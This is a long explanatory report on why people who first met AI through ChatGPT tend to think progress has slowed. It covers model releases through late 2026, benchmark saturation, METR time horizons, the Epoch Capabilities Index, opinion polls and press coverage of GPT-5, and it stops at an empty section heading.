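# Why people who came to AI with ChatGPT often think progress has slowed

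## The claim, the release history and how progress is measured

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose and code. Researchers had been building such models for years, but ChatGPT was the first one that many other people had tried or heard of. This report examines how newcomers, meaning people who began to follow or use AI at that point or later, view its progress.

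Some of them think that progress has since slowed or stopped. This opinion was most prominent in November 2024 and August 2025. In the first case, reports had spread that larger models were bringing smaller gains. The Star's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) presented both the critics' case and the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "there is no wall." In the second, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and several newspapers and magazines took it as a sign that progress had stalled.

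The claim to be explained is that newcomers see a slowdown that longer-standing observers do not see and that measurements of model capabilities do not show. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in the newsletter Obsolete after the GPT-5 launch, argues that journalists judged GPT-5 and GPT-4 against different baselines, comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old and GPT-4 with technology from before the generative AI industry existed.

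Newcomers and veterans do not split neatly on this question, though. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had warned since 2022 that the field could hit a wall, told TIME after the 2024 reports that "now it seems like we are stuck". Obsolete predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but later took the opposite view, mainly because of a new kind of model, according to its article *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*

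Five proposed explanations for the perception don't require a real slowdown. The first is a baseline effect. People judge speed by their starting point and the first interval they saw, and newcomers saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrive less than four months apart. Second, companies now release improvements in many small steps, so no single one stands out. Third, developers have put part of the progress into lower prices, which free users never notice. Fourth, many people use a free or outdated model and judge the whole field by it. Fifth, older models may already have been good enough at common tasks, such as writing a polite email, that a better one feels the same.

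The rival explanation is that progress did slow, at least where most people would notice. If so, the newcomers are right. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### The releases

The history below lists the main releases and what each added. Its first years cover OpenAI's models because those are the ones newcomers used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini, matter more towards the end. Dates up to GPT-4o come from Obsolete, except for the exact day of ChatGPT's release.

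- May 2020: GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but could barely follow an instruction.
- January 2022: InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to do what the user asked.
- November 2022: ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation.
- March 2023: GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text and was dependable enough for Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and others to build it into products.
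- May 2024: GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and speech.
- September 2024: o1-preview, the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The full o1 followed in December.
- December 2024: the announcement of o3, OpenAI's second generation of reasoning model, which beat earlier scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by ten percentage points or more. The public got it in April 2025.
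- February 2025: GPT-4.5, a larger model of the older kind, without the long reasoning.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default. Its defining feature, according to 9to5Mac, was automatic routing between a quick answer and deeper reasoning.
- November and December 2025: GPT-5.1, with warmer and more natural answers, and then GPT-5.2, which OpenAI aimed at professional work.
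- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, which could manage programming tasks about twice as long as the previous leader could, on an estimate that Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, treats with some caution.
- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model that Anthropic gave to very few users. Its successor reached the public in June as Claude Fable 5, with limits on what users could do with it, as DeepLearning.AI described in *Behold Mythos!*.
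- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, which was especially good at operating a computer by itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
- 13 October 2026: Gemini 4 Argon, Google's model for long, multi-step work in software, law and finance, which went on general release to paying users that day, as Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) reported. Gemini 4 Carbon, for engineering jobs that run over several days, opened to paying users on 10 November.
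- 9 November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2. In a demonstration that Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes, it directed more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, whose slides, spreadsheets and documents follow professional conventions more closely, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

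Version numbers are a poor guide to how far the models have come, because companies choose them partly for marketing reasons. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that GPT-6 Astra came out a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which would probably have seemed more deserving of it, according to Obsolete.

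### Benchmarks and saturation

Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed way to mark the answers, that they give to one model after another. MMLU, for example, is a broad test of general and academic knowledge, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises. Scores are normally given as percentages.

Percentage scores stop at 100, which makes it hard to compare gains between successive models. Alex Wilkins wrote in *New Scientist* that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added a few more points. On HumanEval, the scores were zero, 67% and 93.4%. But no successor to GPT-4 could have repeated its 42-point gain on MMLU, however good it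 was, because only 14 points remained. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it can no longer show improvement.

In the same HumanEval results, GPT-4 failed 33% of the exercises and GPT-5 failed 6.6%, so failures fell by a factor of five. Whether that is a small or a large improvement depends on what the reader cares about.

Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a dreadful one both score zero, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains. GPT-3's zero on HumanEval therefore doesn't show how far below the test's level it was. Each benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in the middle, and fast-improving models don't stay there long. On a harder programming test, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo (a late-2023 version of GPT-4) solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved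 65%. Someone who looked only at that test would get quite a different impression of GPT-5 from someone who looked only at MMLU.

Researchers have tried to get round this by replacing the percentage with a quantity that has no ceiling in principle, or by joining many benchmarks into a single long scale.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, used the first method. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

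METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks. Each AI model gets the same tasks, tools for running code, and six attempts at each task. Models do well on tasks that take people a minute and badly on tasks that take people days, so METR fits a smooth curve showing how the chance of success changes with the time people need. The time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%.

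GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish much faster. GPT-5 did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is with somebody new to the job, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, so a reader who imagines an experienced employee will overestimate the model.

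The number also comes from self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The horizon can be very different in other fields. METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That estimate predates the computer-use models of late 2026, but it shows why a programmer and an office worker might honestly disagree about AI.

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the set of tasks limits how long a horizon METR can measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The January 2026 version of the set had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee noted that the confidence interval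 ran from 5 hours to 66. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

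### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI took the other approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different exams. If enough pupils take two exams each, examiners can use the overlap to work out which exams were harder, and then which pupils were stronger.

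Epoch AI estimates three kinds of number together: a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The raw capability scale is arbitrary, so Epoch rescales it to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a capability score, which excludes models with only very low or very high results.

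The formula also shows how a benchmark saturates. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on the puzzles. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, which gives an expected puzzle score of about 98.7%. Another ten points on the index would raise that to about 99.8%, a gain of about one percentage point, compared with 47 for the rise from 140 to 150.

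A single number for general ability is a simplification, as Epoch acknowledges. GPT-6 Astra's score is 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering alone. Developers can also tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, and the index omits whatever the benchmarks leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

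### Level, pace and change of pace

People who argue about whether AI has slowed down are often talking about different quantities. The level of capability is what models can do at a given date, the pace is how much they improve per unit of time, and a change of pace is a speeding up or slowing down of that improvement. Progress can slow while models are still improving quickly, just as a car that brakes from 100 kilometres an hour to 80 is still moving fast.

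The claim that AI progress has slowed is about a change of pace, but people often support it with evidence about the current level of ability ("it still makes silly mistakes") or the size of one release ("GPT-5 is hardly better than o3"). Replies to the claim can have the same problem. Models can now do things that were impossible two years ago, which shows that there has been progress, but the pace could still have halved in that time.

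A new model can be a smaller improvement than the one before it even if progress has sped up slightly. In METR's early estimates, GPT-3 had a time horizon of nine seconds, GPT-4 of five minutes and GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete reads this as a relative slowdown, but points out that the first step took 34 months and the second 29. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.7 months during the first step and every 6.1 months during the second.

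It isn't even certain which of the two steps is larger. Using its January 2026 tasks, METR lowered its estimate of GPT-4's horizon to about three and a half minutes and raised GPT-5's to 3 hours 34 minutes. It did not measure GPT-3 again. If the old figure for GPT-3 holds, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 becomes a factor of 23 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 a factor of 61.

How fast progress appears also depends on the scale. GPT-4 added about five minutes to GPT-3's time horizon and GPT-5 added more than two hours, so progress measured in minutes seems to accelerate sharply. Measured in doublings, the pace looks much steadier. The ECI behaves more like a count of doublings, since Epoch AI found at its launch that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A line on the index therefore bends only when the pace changes.

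A change in the pace of progress is the hardest thing to measure, because it requires two estimates of pace, each based on a handful of models. Epoch AI found in simulations that its method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Detection is harder with real data. When METR revised its tasks and the set of models it measured, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

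## Do people think AI is slowing down?

Journalists, some researchers and some people in Washington have said that AI is stalling. Most of the evidence about everyone else suggests that few think AI has stopped improving, but that evidence is indirect. There seems to be no public poll that asks whether progress is slowing down, and none that compares people who took up AI early with people who came later. Pollsters have asked Americans many times whether AI is developing too fast, and a few times whether it is developing faster than they expected.

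### "Too fast"

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said too quickly and only 2% too slowly. A YouGov poll for The Economist on 9–11 May found that 71% said "too fast", and 65% did when YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). The most recent figure is 64%, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that Fortune reported on 8 October in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

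| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The last column is the remainder after the other three. It explains some of the variation, because more than a tenth of people had no opinion in two of the polls, while almost everyone had one in the other two. Among people with an opinion, 75% said "too fast" in February, 71% in early May, 74% three weeks later and 65% in October. British adults seem to feel much the same. In *UK Compass*, a survey with an effective sample of 2,774, 65% said AI was developing too fast.

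"Too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable, though. Somebody can believe that AI has slowed down and still want it slower.

The split between the parties supports this reading of the answers. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. Both groups had lived through the same releases, so most of that gap probably comes from how they feel about AI, not how fast they think it is moving. YouGov's gap in early May was much smaller, 77% against 68%. By October the leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed one, which may have moved some Republicans, but different organisations ran the two polls, so it's hard to be sure.

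Americans also wanted AI to go slower well before the slowdown stories. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5 came out to bad press, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development. The questions differed, so the results don't make a trend, but they show no sign that GPT-5's reception led the public to relax about AI.

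In the polls, 63% or more of adults say that AI is advancing too quickly, which would be very odd if most of them thought it had stopped advancing. So the belief that AI has hit a wall can't be widespread. The weaker belief, that AI is still improving but more slowly than in 2023, is compatible with every number in the table.

### "Faster than expected"

Quinnipiac University came closer to the question in March 2026, when it asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether the pace of AI development was moving faster than they expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The share saying "faster" was only seven points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, as one would hope from a question that has less to do with approval.

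Public First, a research company, had found the same 51% two years earlier. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) put the rise since 2023 at about a fifth, which makes the 2023 figure a little over 42%. A heading in Public First's 2025 report of the same title describes AI as "continuing to develop faster than Americans expect". So the speed of AI surprised about half of Americans in the spring of 2024 and again in the spring of 2026, after both rounds of stories about AI hitting a wall.

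This question compares progress with what people expected. Someone who expected one impressive new model a year, but got four in the first year and two in the second, would truthfully answer "faster than expected" both times, although the pace had halved. Someone who had expected a slowdown and thought they were seeing it would answer "about as fast". People who think AI is slowing could therefore be among the 51% or the 38% as well as the 8%.

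But according to the baseline explanation, newcomers expected the following years to go on like the first few months. They should therefore answer "not as fast as I expected", and only 8% of Americans did. Perhaps newcomers had revised their expectations by 2026, or had never formed any. Still, 8% is low for a disappointment that is supposed to be common, and the share was low in every generation, from 5% among baby boomers to 9% among the oldest respondents.

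But 8% of American adults is still about 20 million people, enough to make the view seem widespread to anyone who reads comments about AI online.

Press reports tend to combine two different questions about AI's pace: whether it is too fast, and whether it is faster than people expected. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* mentions the 71% who find AI too fast and the 51% who find it faster than they expected in a single line. Neither figure measures whether people think AI is speeding up or slowing down.

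### Newcomers and experts

Almost everyone in these polls is either new to AI chatbots or doesn't use them. Pew found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed the wording in 2026, but taken at face value, the figures mean that more than half of the people who had used ChatGPT by then first tried it after the 2023 survey. Dupont and colleagues found in May 2024 that over 40% of chatbot users had started within the previous three months.

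Almost everyone in a national poll is therefore a newcomer or a non-user, and the poll includes too few veterans to show whether newcomers differ from them.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) comes closest to comparing people by experience, grouping 1,330 Americans by how much they use AI. On one question with answers from very positive to very negative, 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. This question also measures approval rather than whether people think progress has slowed, and some heavy users may have started only recently.

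Experts are a better stand-in for veterans, although they differ from the public in many other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose noticeably among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, but barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25.

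The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, in a stricter version that requires 80% success instead of 50%. The best model's time horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The public's median forecast was three hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2037. These forecasts imply about 1.4 doublings between the two dates, or roughly one every seven years.

That is a large slowdown, since METR estimates that the 50% horizon has recently doubled every 131 days. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast for the whole year.

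It would be wrong to blame newcomers for this, though, because the experts' forecasts also imply a big slowdown. Their medians were 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, which is a doubling every three years or so. The medians of two separate questions may not describe any one person's view, and people are often bad at extrapolating exponential growth. Still, these answers are better evidence of what people think the pace is than any of the opinion polls, and they suggest that the public thinks progress is much slower than the experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the same panel's earlier forecasts. On questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. In other cases the public was more optimistic. For example,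 it gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Someone can expect AI to progress slowly in future without thinking that progress has slowed, because they may never have thought it was fast.

### What people think AI can do

Another approach is to ask people how good AI is and see whether their answers change over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) makes this comparison between 2023 and 2026, using a survey Gallup runs with Bentley University. The title refers to a fall in Americans' approval of AI, not in how capable they think it is. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year.

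Their opinion of AI's abilities went up. The share who say that AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but stayed about the same for hiring recommendations. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as a person. The share who say AI does better barely changed, except for helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

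Five to seven points is a small change for three years in which, on METR's estimates, the time horizon of the best models went from a few minutes to many hours. But the Gallup figures could miss a lot of improvement that people noticed, because they count only people whose answer changed. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI was a terrible financial adviser, and now thinks it is nearly as good as a human one, would answer both times that it is worse than people. The figures do rule out a general feeling that AI has become less capable.

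Around the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how AI compares with professionals today and how they expect it to compare in ten years.

| Skill | AI better now | AI better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
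| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |

Each person rated only 15 of the 22 skills, so differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. People as a group therefore expect almost no progress in translation, software and research from another decade of work. They expect more in medicine and driving, but still a change of under ten points.

Much of the public may think of AI as more or less finished. Or people may divide jobs into those a machine can do and those it can't, and think time makes little difference. Someone who believes a novel has to draw on a human life will give the same answer about AI in 2036 as about AI today. People who hold either view won't be looking out for improvements.

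People can think AI is advancing too quickly and still be unimpressed by it. In YouGov's late May poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 43% said it thinks and reasons worse than humans. Another 17% said it does so better than humans, and 21% said about the same.

Quinnipiac's polls may be the best evidence that people don't notice AI progress. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the models became a good deal better, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Yet when Quinnipiac asked how much AI affects their daily lives, the answers were about the same as a year earlier: 21% said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all.

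### The belief in the press

The clearest statements that AI is slowing down come from people who write about the technology or work on it. In November 2024, Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* attributed the idea to "a quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley", where people had been trying to improve models by adding data and computing power. Few of these people were newcomers to AI, and the public learned of their belief through newspapers.

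Some AI researchers shared the doubts. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* covers a 2025 survey in which some respondents said that benchmark scores had levelled off and that the rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. 79% of respondents said that perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality, but this doesn't measure how many saw a slowdown, since someone can think AI is overrated and also improving quickly.

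When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the doubts reached a much larger audience. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", The New Yorker ran "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times ran "Is AI hitting a wall?" Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, collected these three headlines to argue against them, and called them a growing media consensus. Three headlines are weak evidence of a consensus, and two of them are questions. But these are influential publications, and a reader who followed AI only through them could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

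Lovely's most serious complaint is about how the Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, in an article about AI hitting a wall. The newspaper quoted him as saying that people would naturally focus more on useful applications and less on abstract ideas like AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task). Brundage then posted the rest of his remarks, in which he said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The newspaper added the missing part to its article, but without a correction notice. Lovely suspects that it had chosen its story in advance. Whether or not it had, the cut made Brundage seem to support the idea of a slowdown when he had said the opposite.

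OpenAI deserves a good share of the blame for GPT-5's reception. Altman had said before the launch that the model scared him and was like having a PhD adviser on any subject. Then OpenAI shut off all the older models in ChatGPT without warning, and people who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested until OpenAI restored it. GPT-5 also had technical bugs in the first days. The new automatic routing didn't make clear which model had answered, so users who got a poor reply couldn't tell whether they had seen GPT-5 at its best.

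These failures are weak evidence about the pace of AI research, but they explain why a user might have ended that week thinking that AI had got worse. Business customers seem to have reacted differently. Altman told journalists later that month that their demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the launch, though he had a strong incentive to say so.

### GPT-5 in Washington

The idea that GPT-5 had failed reached Washington within days of its release. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Dave Kasten, an AI safety campaigner who didn't think GPT-5 was a failure, was struck by how widely people in Washington were already discussing what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

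Lovely also suggests that the story changed policy. His main example is Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which export controls had blocked. He places the decision shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July, about three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government had assured it of the licences. After the post, Trump confirmed a deal that gave the government a share of the revenue. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training new models but very good at running existing ones. Lovely also cites a think-tank researcher, quoted in the Financial Times, who thought the administration was now helping other countries adopt American AI, probably because it had come to think a sudden leap to AGI less likely. Selling as much AI as possible looks sensible if officials expect it to remain an ordinary product, but giving a rival the chips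 to run it looks reckless if they expect it to become far more powerful within a few years.

The reasoning is coherent, but GPT-5's reception can't explain a chip decision made before its launch. The administration had made worldwide sales of American chips a priority months before GPT-5 came out, and it had already struck its deal with the United Arab Emirates. Sacks had long described the AI race as a contest for market share. He and his colleagues were already committed to this policy, and the disappointing launch gave them a new argument for it. A more plausible harm is that other officials, who had no fixed view, heard that AI had stalled and put off preparing for stronger systems, though nobody has measured that either.

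If the belief did take hold in Washington, it did not dominate the debate for long. By October 2026 the leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump was resisting because he feared China would gain an advantage.

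## The starting point: what a newcomer saw first

According to the baseline explanation, newcomers think AI progress has slowed because of when they started watching. Their starting point could have misled them in two ways.

Newcomers may think progress has slowed because the first major upgrade they saw came so quickly. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, but 34 months after GPT-3. Anyone who took the shorter wait as normal was bound to find the following years slow. Or they may have expected later updates to match the jump from no chatbot worth using to ChatGPT. No later update could do that, because ChatGPT had introduced them all at once to several years of work that few people had seen.

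The short interval could affect only people who used, or at least read about, both models in early 2023, while the big first encounter could affect anyone whose first chatbot was ChatGPT, whenever they tried it.

### The short first interval

METR's time horizons show how large the effect could be. Obsolete gives an original estimate of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, between GPT-3's nine seconds and GPT-4's five minutes. The pace of progress between two models is the number of months between their releases divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons.

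The increase from 36 seconds to five minutes is a factor of 8.3, or 3.1 doublings. Newcomers saw those doublings in 3.5 months, or one every 1.1 months. The next 4.8 doublings, to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, took 29 months, or one every 6.1 months. So a newcomer who measured progress this way would have seen it slow down about fivefold.

Someone who had followed AI since GPT-3 would have seen progress speed up slightly instead, with the horizon's doubling time falling from 6.7 months to 6.1. They saw the same burst in early 2023 as the newcomers, but for them it followed 30 slow months, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, in which the horizon had doubled only twice, so the burst and the slow period averaged out.

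The pace of progress that newcomers first saw could not have lasted. If the time horizon had kept doubling that fast until August 2025, GPT-5 would have had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person well over a thousand working years.

The interval was short mainly because of OpenAI's release timing. The *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of a training system that OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding and then used for GPT-4. Newcomers therefore saw two results of the same long effort within four months, and the gap between them is a poor measure of how long such an effort takes. If OpenAI had skipped ChatGPT and released GPT-4 first, the public's first interval would have been of ordinary length.

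### How solid are these numbers?

The calculation depends heavily on GPT-3.5's estimate of 36 seconds, which is one of the less reliable ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI advertises as equivalent, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models. They also had few tasks that take a person between 15 seconds and four minutes, and GPT-3.5's estimate falls in that range.

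Only a very large error would remove the slowdown, though. A horizon that doubles every 6.1 months grows by about half in 3.5 months. For GPT-4's horizon to have been only that much longer than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5's would have to have been around 3 minutes 20 seconds, more than five times the estimate.

METR's revised estimates from January 2026, which lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's, provide a second check. They omit GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the last column below keeps the old figures for those two.

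| Step | Time between releases | Months per doubling, original estimates | Months per doubling, revised estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | 3.5 months | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With the revised figures, the newcomer's slowdown shrinks from a factor of about five to about three and a half. The long-standing observer now sees a clear acceleration, from 7.5 months per doubling to 4.9. In April 2026, after METR had also corrected a mistake in its calculations, Lee gave rounded figures of 30 seconds, four minutes and three hours, which imply that the newcomer's slowdown is a factor of about four and a half.

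The uncertainty about GPT-4 itself matters more. METR's revised range for it is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The newcomer's slowdown is less than twofold at the bottom of that range and nearly sixfold at the top. Changing only GPT-4's figure probably exaggerates the spread, because errors for different models tend to go in the same direction, as Kwa and colleagues point out. So the calculation probably does show a slowdown for the newcomer, but "fivefold" is a rough figure.

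ChatGPT users see answers to their own questions, not time horizons, and an eightfold increase in time horizon may not have made those answers seem eight times better. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it conceded that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and came out only when a task was complex enough. On a simulated bar exam, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

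Much of the later progress is even harder to see in a chat. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed runs. In 12 of the 31 runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1 did this in 2 of 32. That is a big improvement for anyone who leaves a model to work alone, but a person who asks one question and reads one answer would never see it.

### Comparing whole generations

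Many people who defended GPT-5 compared it with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3. Epoch AI did this in some detail. On METR's original estimates it found a 36-fold gain in time horizon from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it judged both to be consistent with the long-term trend. (The factors come out as 33 and 27 if GPT-4's horizon is five minutes, but METR's unrounded estimate was 5.4.)

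Epoch also compared benchmark scores. To capture "perceived progress", it chose tests for each step that people in AI had often cited at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with. It couldn't use the same tests for both steps, because most of those on which GPT-3 had scored reasonably were saturated by 2025. For GPT-5 it used harder material, including advanced science questions and mock exams for an American mathematics competition. Epoch found dramatic gains at both steps.

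Epoch calls the comparison difficult and subjective, and acknowledges two weaknesses in it. It could not get scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions, one of them from April 2024, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was. It also measured gains in percentage points, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as one from 50% to 55%.

The earlier model also did badly on the chosen tests, which left so much room to improve that almost any decent successor would have shown a dramatic gain. The benchmark comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but weak evidence that the step was as large as the one before. The time horizons are better for comparing the size of the steps, since METR ran every model on the same kind of tasks.

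Neither comparison matches what newcomers experienced, because they never used GPT-3. As Obsolete notes, early ChatGPT users were astonished by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step multiplied the time horizon by about eight, less than a third of the factor between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If newcomers had gone straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, they should have been more impressed than they were in March 2023. But they had waited eight times as long for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, and most of them had tried other models in between.

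### The big first encounter

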